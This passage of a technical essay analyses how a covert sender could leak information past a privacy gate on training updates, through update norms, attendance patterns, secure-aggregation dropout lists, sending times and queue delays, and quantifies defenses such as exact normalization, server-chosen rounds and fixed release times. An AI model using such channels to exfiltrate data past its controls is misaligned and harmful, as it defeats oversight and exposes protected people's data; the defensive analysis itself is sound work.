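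The drawback of exact normalization is that it discards an update's size, which is useful for training. *Smoothed Normalization for Efficient Distributed Private Optimization* (Shulgin, Khirirat and Richtárik, 2025) gives a small example with two participants and a model consisting of a single number, x. One participant's data fit best at x = 3 and the other's at x = −3, so the best compromise is 0. At x = 2, the first participant's gradient gives a move of +1 and the second's a move of −5, so the average takes the model towards 0. After exact normalization the moves are +1 and −1, which cancel, so the model never leaves 2. The same happens at any x between −3 and 3.

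Ordinary clipping has this problem too when C is small. With C = 1, it turns the same two moves into +1 and −1. A single sender's successive updates can cancel in the same way if they come from different parts of its data. Its updates also don't shrink as the model approaches the best solution, so the model keeps overshooting unless the learning rate falls.

### Smoothed normalization

A popular compromise is to add a small constant γ to the norm before dividing:

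Δ → C · Δ/(‖Δ‖ + γ).

Long updates end up with norms close to C, while very short ones stay short, so the model can converge. Bu and colleagues use γ = 0.01 by default. The table shows the norm each method produces when C = 1.

| Norm going in | Clipping | Exact normalization | Smoothed normalization, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.909 |
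| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |

Every norm in the last column is different. An output norm of m corresponds to an input norm of γm/(1 − m), so a receiver that sees m exactly can recover the input norm exactly. The sender can also produce any value of m below 1 by choosing the input norm, so a report with 1,024 distinguishable levels still carries 10 bits.

For long updates, smoothed normalization is worse than clipping at hiding the norm, because it gives norms of 1 and 10 different outputs, while clipping gives them the same one. Bu and colleagues present this as a benefit, since a longer gradient always stays longer than a shorter one. They designed the method to make private training easier, which it does well, but it does not close a norm channel. If the norm is visible without noise, the gate needs exact normalization.

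### What padding costs in training

Smoothing has the stronger convergence guarantee. Bu and colleagues bound how far training remains from a point where the gradient is zero and the model has stopped improving. With smoothing, the bound falls to zero in proportion to T^(−¼), where T is the number of steps, the same rate as ordinary training. With exact normalization, the bound never falls below a level that depends on how much the gradients of individual examples vary.

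Their proof assumes that the scatter is symmetric. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) drop that assumption in *Normalized/Clipped SGD with Perturbation for Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization*, and their bound for smoothed normalization keeps a term that does not vanish however long training runs. A larger smoothing constant shrinks this term but increases the rest of the bound. It also leaves more of the norm visible, so raising the constant to help training weakens the padding.

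Shulgin and colleagues avoid the bias with error feedback. Each participant keeps a running estimate of its gradient and sends only the smoothed and noised difference between the gradient and the estimate. It then adds a fraction of the smoothed difference to the estimate, so later messages can include what earlier ones left out. They prove that this converges with privacy noise, up to an error that depends on the noise and on how good the first estimates were. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs does not assume a limit on the size of the gradients. It requires a smoothing constant above zero, so it does not cover exact normalization.

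The method's best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 77.56% with a privacy budget of ε = 8, compared with 85.78% without privacy noise. When the server also normalized the combined step, the best accuracy fell to 72.21%, but the results depended much less on the learning rate. This extra normalization happens after the noise is added, so it hides nothing from the receiver, and a designer who only wants to close the norm channel can leave it out.

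In practice, normalization often lowers accuracy less than the theory suggests. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on four tasks at ε = 3. Exact normalization scored up to 1.2 percentage points below clipping and tied with it on one task. Smoothed normalization beat clipping on three of the four. Yang and colleagues also found that clipping and smoothed normalization reach similar accuracy, and that normalization is easier to tune.

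The 2026 results are more mixed. In Mehmood and colleagues' experiments, normalization and fixed clipping at default settings differed by at most 0.3 points across seven combinations of task and privacy budget. *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (Parsarad, Shandilya and Wagner, 2026) compared methods for outlining tissue and disease in medical scans, including two versions of smoothed normalization, Auto-S and NSGD, whose formulas differ only in the name of the constant. Auto-S did about as well as clipping on retinal scans, with a Dice score (the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect) of around 0.71 on one data set. NSGD had the weakest results on that data set.

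The gap between two methods with the same formula presumably comes from the constant or the tuning. NSGD also preserved the gradient's direction best, so preserving direction does not guarantee a good model. Parsarad and colleagues mainly used ε = 200, a very loose privacy budget, so their results are a poor guide to training with strong noise.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns normalization of single examples or of updates from many participants. There has been little testing of how much accuracy an isolated system with one sender loses under exact normalization. The RoBERTa results suggest a loss of about one point, but the example with two participants shows that the loss could be far larger when the data produce conflicting updates.

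### An extra coordinate

The gate can pad an update to a norm of exactly C, without changing any of its numbers, by appending one more: √(C² − ‖Δ‖²). With C = 3.5, the update (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 3.43). The server drops the added number on receipt, so the padding does not bias training. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) mentions this trick in a footnote but leaves out the square root.

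The fourth number reveals the norm to anyone who can read it, so it needs noise as much as the other three. Even with Gaussian noise on all four, padding can make the norm much easier to find. A receiver that would otherwise have to know the update's direction to get up to 0.16 bits from the norm can read the last number instead, although the total still can't exceed the payload limit. A gate could drop the extra number after adding the noise, but the result would be the same as if it had never padded the update.

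The extra coordinate is useful when the next step works only on vectors of a fixed norm. One such step is PrivUnit, which adds noise to a direction. Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues at Apple and Stanford introduced it in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018).

### Separate noise for direction and length

Bhowmick and colleagues split an update into its direction and length, add noise to each separately, and multiply the results. The direction gets a privacy budget of ε₁ and the length gets ε₂, so the whole release satisfies differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂.

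PrivUnit replaces the true direction of an update with a random point on a sphere. With probability p, which is at least one half, it draws the point from a cap around the true direction, and otherwise from the rest of the sphere. It then multiplies the point by a constant so that its expected value is the true direction. The constant is the same for every input, so every output has the same norm. Asi and colleagues cite a proof that no other unbiased method with the same ε has a lower worst-case error.

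ScalarDP randomizes the length. It divides the range from 0 to a maximum length, which can be C, into k equal steps, giving k + 1 levels. It rounds the length at random to a neighboring level so that the average equals the original length. It keeps that level with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. It then rescales the result to remove the bias introduced by the random replacement.

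With ε = 1, the recommended k is 2, so there are three levels. An update of full length C comes out as 1.87 C 58% of the time, as 0.50 C 21% of the time, and as −0.87 C, which reverses its direction, 21% of the time. The average is C, as it should be, but any single release is a very rough estimate. The sender can transmit at most 0.18 bits per release. At ε = 3 there are four levels, the method keeps the right level 87% of the time, and the sender can transmit at most 1.24 bits.

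Budgets for the direction are usually much larger. Asi and colleagues give a typical range of 4 to 12. A guarantee of ε limits the information in each release to ε nats, or 1.44ε bits, so the limit for this range is 6 to 17 bits per update. Bhowmick and colleagues defend large values of ε by arguing that a curious onlooker who knows little about the data beforehand still couldn't reconstruct it. Like Bourne and Allison's bound on reconstruction, this argument covers onlookers but not a receiver that has agreed on a code with the sender. Matching the 0.72 bits of Gaussian noise at z = 1 would require a combined ε of about 0.5, and the error grows in proportion to 1/ε² when ε is below 1.

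ScalarDP may be more useful to a gate for telemetry. The gate could send the update with Gaussian noise as before, and occasionally release the update's norm to the engineers through ScalarDP. At ε = 1, the average of 100 such reports is accurate to within about 11% of C (one standard deviation), and the sender can transmit at most 18 bits through all 100. With 1,000 reports, the error falls to about 3.5% of C, but the limit on what the sender can transmit rises to 178 bits, enough for an encryption key.

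## Taking part and dropping out

Even if a gate pads every update to the same norm, the sender can still choose whether to send one. If skipping a slot has no consequences, the sender and receiver can agree beforehand on what a missing update means. Clipping and noise don't prevent this, because they only change updates that are sent.

### Counting the patterns

If the sender can skip any slot and the receiver always detects each skip, the choice to take part or skip conveys one bit per slot. That gives 5,000 bits over 5,000 slots, compared with about 3,600 through the payload at z = 1.

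Accidents reduce this, but less than one might expect. Suppose the network loses a tenth of the updates that the sender submits. The errors go in one direction only: a missing update may be a skip or an accident, but an update that arrives proves that the sender sent it. With a loss rate of p, the capacity of such a channel is

log₂(1 + (1 − p) · p^(p/(1 − p))) bits per slot,

which is 0.76 bits for p = 0.1. If the receiver instead misread both presence and absence 10% of the time, the capacity would be only 0.53 bits.

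Having the gate discard some updates at random makes absences ambiguous, but it reduces the leak too little to justify the lost training. Discarding half of the updates leaves 0.32 bits per slot. Discarding nine-tenths loses most of the model's training and still leaves 0.055 bits per slot, or about 274 bits over 5,000 slots, which is enough for two 128-bit keys.

Many systems limit how often a participant can contribute. A sender that can pick any 10 rounds out of 100 has about 17 trillion patterns to choose from, so its choice can convey up to 44 bits. That is less than half of what it could convey without the limit, but it comes to 4.4 bits per update, about six times the most that an update's payload can convey at z = 1.

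Another common rule is a minimum separation: two contributions from the same participant have to be at least s rounds apart. An allowed pattern of n rounds ends either in a skip, which can follow any allowed pattern of n − 1 rounds, or in an update, which must come after s − 1 skips and can follow any allowed pattern of n − s rounds. The number of patterns therefore satisfies

N(n) = N(n − 1) + N(n − s),

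and in the long run each extra round multiplies it by the number x for which xˢ = xˢ⁻¹ + 1. For s = 2, this is the Fibonacci sequence, x is the golden ratio, and the sender gets 0.69 bits per round. For s = 10, it gets 0.26 bits. A gap five times as long removes only about 60% of the capacity, because a sender that contributes less often has more freedom about when to do so.

### Sixty-five bits from a keyboard

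Google's older keyboard system limited both how often a phone took part and how soon it could take part again. No phone took part in more than 8 of the first 5,000 rounds of the English model, and Daly and colleagues report that any two contributions from the same phone were at least 561 rounds apart.

A phone that contributes exactly eight times must stay idle for 560 rounds after each of the first seven contributions. That leaves 5,000 − 7 · 560 = 1,080 rounds, from which eight can be chosen in about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ ways. Patterns with fewer contributions bring the total to about 5 × 10¹⁹, or a little over 2⁶⁵, so a phone that could choose freely among them all would convey about 65 bits.

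The payload limit for the same run is less than a hundredth of what the pattern of attendance could carry. According to Daly and colleagues, the older system used a noise multiplier of 7.38 and would have needed 9.54 to bring ρ down to 0.232. Since ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the multiplier, the actual ρ was about 0.39, which caps the payload at 0.56 bits per phone over all 5,000 rounds.

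*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figures for about twenty earlier keyboard models. The table shows two of those models next to the English one.

| Model | Rounds | Smallest gap | Most contributions per phone | Pattern limit (bits) | Payload limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,000 | 561 | 8 | 65 | 0.56 |
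| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 30 | 0.65 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 54 | 8 | 43 | 2.7 |

The pattern limit per round is about ten times as high for Portugal as for Brazil because Portugal has far fewer phones. Xu and colleagues estimate 0.83 million in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. Each round needed at least 6,500 contributions, so phones in a smaller population have to contribute again sooner. With a million phones, they can't all wait more than about 153 rounds between contributions. In an isolated system with a single sender, no training happens in any round the sender skips.

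The 65 bits are an upper bound because a phone can always stay out of a round but can't guarantee that it gets into one. It has to be charging and on an unmetered network, and the server has to pick it. Daly and colleagues report that while the older system trained a Japanese model over 38 days, about 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

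The bound also assumes that the phone follows the rules. Xu and colleagues describe how Google enforced the gap with a timer on each phone that kept it from volunteering again too soon. For the English model, the timer ran for six days, during which the server completed about 600 rounds. Their privacy guarantee covers only "well-behaved clients", and a sender that controls its phone could presumably ignore the timer. The count would then be far higher than 2⁶⁵ unless the server checked the gap itself.

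The operator may also see more than completed contributions. A phone that offers to take part has still contacted the server even if the server rejects it, so a log of those contacts is another record of the phone's presence, which server selection does not obscure.

### Why secure aggregation needs a list of absentees

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but it usually can't hide which clients took part, because the server has to know which ones are missing to compute the sum.

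Suppose two participants with updates a and b agree on a random vector r. One sends a + r and the other sends b − r, and the masks cancel when the server adds the two messages. If the second participant drops out after agreeing on r, the server has only a + r, which it can't use. Somebody has to help the server remove r, and that requires knowing whose message is missing.

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) divides secure aggregation into three phases: participants exchange keys, upload masked updates, and then send the extra information needed to remove the leftover masks. After the upload phase, the server broadcasts the identities of the dropouts to all participants. The receiver can therefore be any other participant, and doesn't need to run the server or watch the network.

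Adding a layer of relays between the server and the participants doesn't necessarily hide who has dropped out. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2026), relays tell the server which of their users remain, and the server sends the combined list back through the relays.

Tolerating unreliable connections can let a sender transmit more information per round. Earlier schemes treated anyone who missed the upload as also absent from the mask-removal phase, which leaves three patterns of attendance per round, or 1.58 bits. Zhu and colleagues drop this assumption because a phone may lose its connection briefly and then return. This is sensible for honest phones, but it also lets a sender use four patterns, or 2 bits per round, to signal to a server that sees both phases.

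The server can also lie about which participants dropped out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, describes how a malicious server could mark a participant as missing, have the others reconstruct its mask, and then read the update it had already received. The standard remedy is to add a second mask, which the others won't help remove if they believe the participant has dropped out. This protects the contents of the update but doesn't hide the list of dropouts.

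### Noise that leaves with the device

Dropouts also weaken the payload limit in systems where each participant supplies a share of the noise. If 16 participants each add a sixteenth of the required variance and four of them drop out, the total noise has only three-quarters of the required variance. Because the payload limit is inversely proportional to the variance, it rises by a third.

Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, measured how much privacy is lost when participants drop out. They simulated participants using the availability records of 100 unreliable users from a dataset covering 136,000 mobile devices, and had 16 participants at a time train image classifiers. The privacy budget was ε = 6, but because the dropouts' noise was missing, training used 8.6 on one dataset and 7.9 on the other.

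The obvious fixes were not very good. Stopping training when the privacy budget ran out left the models 19% to 29% less accurate than models trained without privacy. Adding extra noise in advance to allow for dropouts worked if the guessed dropout rate was right, but a guess of 50% that was nearly ideal for one dataset noticeably reduced accuracy on the other. The server could add the missing noise itself, but only after seeing the sum without that noise, which defeats the purpose if nobody trusts the server.

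Dordis, originally called Hyades, adds more noise than it needs and then removes the excess. Suppose the system must tolerate four dropouts among 16 participants. Each participant adds a twelfth of the required variance, so any 12 of them supply enough. Each builds its noise from several pieces, and each piece is generated from a short random seed. Once the server knows how many participants have dropped out, the rest send it the seeds for the pieces that are no longer needed, and the server subtracts those pieces. Sending seeds saves bandwidth because a seed takes about 20 bytes, while the noise is as long as the model.

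This method keeps the noise at the planned level, but it depends on an accurate count of the senders present. A gate that draws all of the noise itself avoids this problem, because a sender's absence doesn't reduce the noise.

### Taking sums apart

A server can also use records of who took part to work out what was in the updates. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three participants, of whom two take part in each of three rounds. The server learns only the sums x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₃. If the updates stay the same from round to round, it can add the first and last sums, subtract the middle one, and halve the result to get x₁ exactly. It can recover the other two updates the same way, even though secure aggregation worked as intended in every round.

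So and colleagues show that if a server picks a fixed fraction of N participants at random each round, it can almost certainly recover every individual update after N rounds, provided the updates don't change.

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a server can recover individual updates from their sums without being told who took part in each round. The attack uses only the sum from each round and routine device logs that show how often each participant trained within each block of rounds. The server can also hold the shared model fixed for many rounds, so that participants keep computing similar updates.

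The attack uses the fact that the observed sums are the product of two unknown tables. The first, the attendance table, has a row for each round and a column for each participant, with a 1 wherever that participant took part and a 0 elsewhere. The second contains the individual updates. Each column of the attendance table must be a combination of the observed sums and contain only zeros and ones, so a solver can search for columns that meet both conditions. Once the solver has found the whole table, ordinary least-squares fitting recovers the updates.

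Without the logs, the search is infeasible beyond about 30 rounds, and the columns can't be matched to participants. The logs solve both problems. In the paper's example, they record that a participant trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. This cuts the possible attendance patterns for those ten rounds from 1,024 to 100 and links them to a particular device.

Lam and colleagues tested the attack on artificial updates, with 10% of participants in each round and participation counts for every ten rounds. They recovered the complete attendance table for as many as 1,024 participants in minutes on a 64-core computer. Coarser counts and higher participation rates made the attack harder, but observing more rounds compensated for this.

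They then tried real training, with 100 participants, 200 rounds and a small image classifier. Each participant took several local steps, so its updates varied between rounds. The attack still recovered the attendance table exactly in most settings, but only 6% of it in the worst. A separate test measured how well an attacker could reconstruct a private image. The image quality was 36.5 decibels (higher is better) from a single user's update and 6.1 from the sum of 32 updates. Splitting the sum into individual updates first brought the quality back to the single-user level.

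The attack requires a server that deliberately keeps the model fixed, and logs that link counts to devices. Lam and colleagues suggest collecting fewer statistics or adding noise to them, though they acknowledge that this makes the system harder to run. Either change would protect honest participants, but a sender working with the server can still share its own participation record.

So and colleagues propose a different defense, choosing participants in fixed batches. If the members of a batch always take part together, the server can recover at most the batch's sum. Larger batches give more protection, but they leave fewer usable participants per round on average, which slows training. But in the simplest version, the server uses a batch only if every member is available, so a single covert sender can keep its whole batch out of a round.

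A later paper, *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), uses the same kind of attendance table to infer properties of individual participants' data. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026), Yu, Ji and colleagues attack networks that have no central server, where each participant averages its model with those of its neighbors. Colluding participants in different parts of the network see different, overlapping sums. They don't know which models went into each sum or with what weights, but Yu and colleagues turn the task of recovering the models into the hidden subset sum problem, a known problem in cryptography, and solve it. The attack recovered individual updates on image, tabular and text data, and the colluding participants did not have to deviate from the protocol.

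*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the sums alone reveal about one participant. It finds that the leak shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of participants and grows with the number of rounds. With 20 participants training on small photographs, the leak was under 5% of the information in a batch of data.

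Their bound allows a deliberate sender to transmit much more information. It includes a term of ½ log₂(N/(N − 1)) bits for every independent direction in which updates vary. For N = 20 participants and a million such directions, this term alone is 37,000 bits per round. The bound also assumes that all participants behave honestly. Only the other participants' updates obscure the sender's.

If the system adds noise to each sum, the limit from ρ holds even for a receiver that knows the complete attendance record, because the calculation does not depend on attendance being secret.

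### Who picks the rounds

A sender that chooses which 10 of 100 rounds to send updates in can convey 44 bits through that choice. If the gate or the server draws the 10 rounds at random, the sender can only decline some of them, which conveys at most 10 bits. It is therefore worth having the gate or the server choose the rounds, even if the sender can still refuse to take part.

A public source of randomness can select the participants for each round, as in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). A sender then can't choose its own rounds, but everyone knows when it should be present, so every absence is easy to detect.

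Jiang and colleagues mention another option, verifiable random functions, which produce a random number and a proof that its owner computed it correctly. They want to stop a malicious server from filling a round with its accomplices, but the same proof could stop a sender from joining rounds for which it has no valid draw. No proof can force the sender to join when it does have one, so it can still send the remaining bits by dropping out, unless something else fills the gap, such as a dummy update from the gate.

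Selection by the server is also independent of the participants only if its criteria are. Several methods cited by So and colleagues speed up training by picking participants according to their local loss. If the participants report that loss themselves, a sender can influence when the server picks it, which server selection was supposed to prevent.

### Random draws have to be hidden and honest

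Random participation can also reduce the noise needed for the same privacy guarantee, if nobody can tell when a person's data was used. The payload then reveals less about that data, as in Bourne and Allison's bounds. Privacy researchers call this effect amplification by sampling.

*Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2022) calculates how much the privacy guarantee depends on keeping the draw secret. In its scheme, each participant decides at random whether to join, then randomly samples its own examples. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise needed for the same per-round guarantee (ε = 0.015, with C = 1).

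| Setting | Random draw, hidden | Random draw, visible | Everyone joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,264 participants with 30 examples each; 0.1% join | 1.065 | 7.65 | 22.4 |
| 697 participants with 1,000 examples each; 10% join | 0.646 | 0.873 | 1.103 |

In the first setting, if designers wrongly believed the draw was hidden, their system would have about a seventh of the noise it needed. A visible draw is still better than none, since a person whose device stays out of a round reveals nothing in that round. The second setting depends much less on secrecy, because most of the randomness comes from sampling examples within each device.

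Hiding which devices are sampled for a round is difficult. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz assume a trusted server and connections that conceal even the fact that a device is communicating. For an untrusted server, they suggest that devices sitting out a round send pure noise, so that a message always arrives. This gives up the savings in communication that are a main reason for sampling participants. Even if the sampling is hidden, when each device contributes many examples, its effect on the sum may be large enough to show whether it took part.

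*Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi, 2022) describes a protocol that requires less trust. Each device flips its own biased coin to decide whether to join. If it joins, it sends a noised report to a trusted shuffler, which removes the identities and passes on the reports in random order. The server learns how many devices joined but not which ones.

A shuffler makes it hard for a covert sender to signal by joining or dropping out if the crowd is large. With 10,000 devices that each join 1% of the time, the number of reports varies by about 10 from round to round, so the presence of one device can convey only about 0.002 bits. If the sender is the only device, the count is either 0 or 1 and reveals whether it joined.

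All of these schemes also depend on participants following the draw. Liew and colleagues assume that users are curious but honest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, also assume that participants don't deviate from the protocol. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary phone owners.

A malicious sender has good reason to cheat on the coin toss that decides whether it joins a round. The toss happens on its own device, where nobody can check it, and a well-chosen pattern of attendance can look just like a random one. If the sender has told the receiver which rounds it will join, the draw is not hidden from the receiver, and the amplification disappears for the data the sender wants to leak. When that data belongs to a hospital's patients, the patients lose the protection. A gate should therefore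 count the full payload limit, 0.72 bits at z = 1, for every update it releases, however rarely the sender is supposed to take part.

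## When messages are sent and how long they are

A sender that submits an update in every slot can still choose when within the slot to send it. If each slot lasts an hour and the receiver reads arrival times to the second, the sender has 3,600 moments to choose from, so each update's timing carries log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8 bits. That is 16 times the payload's limit at z = 1. Eleven updates are enough for a 128-bit key, and 5,000 updates carry about 59,000 bits. A clock ten times as precise adds 3.3 bits per update.

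### Random delay

An obvious defense is for the gate to hold each update for a random time. Suppose the sender can submit an update at any moment in a window of length W, and the gate adds a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to J. When W/J is a whole number, the sender can still convey

log₂(1 + W/J) bits per update.

Suppose the sender can send an update at any time in a 60-minute window, and the update arrives after a random delay spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes. The sender then uses seven sending times, at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes. An update sent at 20 minutes arrives between 20 and 30, and one sent at 30 arrives between 30 and 40, so the receiver can tell them apart, and the choice among seven times carries 2.8 bits. No code does better, because all arrivals fall within a 70-minute range and the delay spreads each sending time evenly over 10 of those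 minutes.

A random delay of up to the length of the submission window still lets the sender transmit one bit. The sender submits the update at either the start or the end of the window, and the two ranges of possible arrival times don't overlap.

With longer delays the ranges overlap, and the capacity is W/J bits. If the delay can be up to 10 hours, an update sent at the start of a one-hour window arrives between hours 0 and 10, and one sent at the end arrives between hours 1 and 11. Nine times out of ten, the arrival time fits both send times. Otherwise, the receiver learns the bit with certainty.

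| Longest random delay | Bits per update | Bits over 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None, times read to the second | 11.8 | 59,000 |
| 1 minute | 5.9 | 30,000 |
| 10 minutes | 2.8 | 14,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 hours | 0.1 | 500 |

These figures assume that the receiver knows which slot each update belongs to, for instance because the updates carry numbers.

Random delays of up to 83 minutes are needed to reduce the timing channel to the payload's 0.72 bits. Beyond that, doubling the delay only halves the leak, whereas doubling the noise on the payload cuts its limit to a quarter. Random delay is an inefficient way to hide a sending time, especially since a gate that releases updates only at set times can hide it completely.

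### Waiting in a queue

Some gates add random delay as a side effect of processing updates one at a time, because each update takes an unpredictable time. Such a gate is a single-server queue. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, studied how much a sender can convey through such a queue purely by choosing when its messages join. For a given average processing time, the capacity is lowest when processing times follow an exponential distribution, and even then it is 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, per average processing time. In an earlier conference paper of the same name, Anantharam and Verdú (1994) compared this worst case for the sender to Gaussian noise on ordinary channels.

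If processing takes 10 minutes on average, the floor is 0.53 bits every 10 minutes, or about 16,000 bits over 5,000 hours.

A gate can also limit how often the sender submits. With exponential processing times, each message conveys up to the base-2 logarithm of the average spacing between messages divided by the average processing time. If messages average an hour apart and take an average of 6 minutes to process, each conveys up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Raising the average processing time to 54 minutes cuts this to 0.15 bits, but keeps the queue busy 90% of the time. With the random arrivals that make the best use of the channel, a message spends an average of nine hours in the queue.

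Adversarial delays don't close the channel either. In *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú (2000) considered a server that tries to jam the signal by adding arbitrary delays. The sender can still achieve 0.53 bits per average total delay, which includes both the normal processing time and the added time. If the gate's jamming doubles the average total delay, it halves this guaranteed rate.

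That result applies to gates that only delay messages, not to gates that can also send their own, such as dummy updates.

A gate that delays each update independently, instead of making updates wait in line, needs a limit on how many the sender can submit. Sundaresan and Verdú (2006) show in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels* that capacity is infinite with an unlimited number of parallel servers, because the sender can submit messages in batches of any size. Allowing only one update per slot prevents such batches.

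A message can carry information in both its timing and its contents. *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (Aptel and Tchamkerten, 2017) restates the rule from the 1996 paper that, at any given rate of messages, the timing capacity and the capacity of the contents add. With exponentially distributed processing times and a payload that carries 0.72 bits, the sender can convey at most about 0.88 bits per average processing time, compared with 0.53 from timing alone. To reach that maximum, it sends messages more often than it would if only their timing mattered.

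Aptel and Tchamkerten also study what happens if the sender learns when its earlier messages left the queue. This feedback doesn't increase capacity when processing times are exponentially distributed, but it does for some other distributions, including the uniform one. That is a reason to hide release times from the sender when a gate delays updates at random.

### Arrival times in asynchronous training

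In asynchronous training, the server applies each update when it arrives instead of waiting for a round to finish, so other participants may change the model several times while one is computing. An update's staleness is the number of versions that have passed since the participant downloaded its copy, and it increases with the time the participant takes. If the model goes through 100 versions an hour, a sender that can delay its update by up to an hour can choose among about 101 values of staleness, which could carry up to 6.7 bits.

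A receiver may not need a log to learn this timing. Servers often give stale updates less weight, because those updates correct a version of the model that has since been replaced. If the gate has already added noise, the weight shrinks the noise along with the update, and the receiver can measure the size of the noise precisely, as it can when the gate adjusts C. A receiver that downloads the model before and after the update can therefore work out the weight, and from that the staleness.

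Giving every update the same weight removes that clue, but a receiver that can tell which participant caused each new version still learns roughly when that participant's update arrived.

Synchronous training also exposes timing if the server waits for every participant, because the slowest one determines when the next round starts and all the others can see when that happens. Google's phone system drops phones that respond too late. This limits how long one phone can delay a round, but it turns a very late update into a missing one.

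### Fixed running times

An update's sending time usually depends on how long the computation took. Haeberlen and colleagues showed that adding noise to the answer to a database query doesn't hide the query's running time, and they also built a defense.

Their system, Fuzz, splits a query into small pieces that each examine one row, and gives every piece the same amount of time. Fuzz waits if a piece finishes early, and if a piece runs over, Fuzz stops it and uses a default answer that the query's author supplied in advance. The total time then depends only on the number of rows, which the researchers treat as public.

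The noise that Fuzz already adds keeps the default answer from leaking information. The default lies within the range of answers that the piece could have given anyway, and the noise is large enough to hide any change in one row's answer within that range. This holds only if the time limit applies to each row separately. With one deadline for the whole query, a single row could use up all the time and change the result for every row after it.

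Stopping a piece also takes time, and a malicious piece can try to delay the stop by filling memory that the system must then clear. Fuzz confines each piece to its own region of memory, which it can discard in a single step, and allows a fixed 10 microseconds for the cleanup.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested five malicious queries on a web-server log and census data. Each was designed to change its running time if a certain person was in the database. On an unprotected system, four created a difference of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, and the fifth, which signaled by stopping early, created a difference of 6 milliseconds. Under Fuzz, all five differences were below a microsecond, too small for the researchers to measure reliably even on the machine itself.

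Honest queries became 2.5 to 6.8 times slower, mostly because of the time Fuzz spent waiting. The slowest took 12.7 seconds on 10,000 rows. That overhead would matter little for a gate that exports one update an hour.

The defense protects only against an observer at the other end of a network connection. An observer on the same machine could still watch the processor's caches or memory use. The remote protection also had a gap, because some floating-point instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. Jin and colleagues cite later work that used these timing differences to leak information from differentially private systems, including Fuzz.

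### The time it takes to draw noise

Jin and colleagues traced a timing leak in whole-number noise to the way the noise is drawn. One common method is to flip a biased coin until it comes up heads and count the flips. Larger noise takes more flips and so more time. A receiver that knows how large the noise was can nearly undo it, since only the sign is missing.

In tests of two software libraries, one of them Google's, the average time to draw noise rose linearly with the size of the noise. The averages were taken over at least a million draws. One of the two libraries used a binary search instead of coin flips, but it still took more steps to find a rare, large value.

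It is less clear how much a single timing reveals. When the attacker guessed the size of the noise from 0 to 9, it was right between 13.6% and 42.1% of the time, depending on the library and settings. Small values are much more common than large ones, so in the setting where the attacker did best, always guessing zero would be right about 46% of the time. Jin and colleagues instead compare the attacker with a random guess, which would be right 10% of the time.

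Their attack on a complete query has a similar problem. The attacker had to tell whether a total of people's credit included a particular person's 5,000. It succeeded 69.15% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% of the time with less noise. An attacker without timing information who picked whichever of the two true totals was closer to the published one would succeed about 69.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10, the weakest privacy they tested. The straight-line relationship shows that the leak exists, but these success rates don't show that it helped the attacker.

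This leak is a smaller risk for a gate than for a database, because a gate draws noise for every coordinate. An observer sees only the total time for perhaps a million draws, and Jin and colleagues expect the attack to work less well in that case. Padding each draw to a fixed 41 microseconds made their query 10.5% slower. The gate can instead draw the noise before the slot begins, so that the drawing time doesn't affect when the update leaves.

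### Making the running time private

Haeberlen and colleagues also considered adding random time to a query, but left the details open. Ratliff and Vadhan worked them out in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*. Their method needs a bound t on how much one contributor's data can change the running time. The program then waits for a random time drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale t/ε, centered on a positive delay μ and cut off at zero and at some maximum. This makes the running time differentially private with parameters ε and

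δ = 2 · e^(−ε(μ − t)/t).

Solving for the average delay gives μ = t · (1 + ln(2/δ)/ε). With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, μ is 15.5 times t. If one person's data changes the running time by at most a millisecond, an average delay of 15.5 milliseconds is enough to hide that change.

Ratliff and Vadhan prefer a definition that applies to the running time for each possible output separately. The more familiar definition treats the output and the running time as a single pair. When δ is above zero, a program that meets the familiar definition could, with probability δ, output a special value and then reveal all its data through its running time. Their definition rules this out. It also allows separate privacy budgets for the output and the running time, so a designer can make the timing private by using longer waits, without changing the accuracy of the output.

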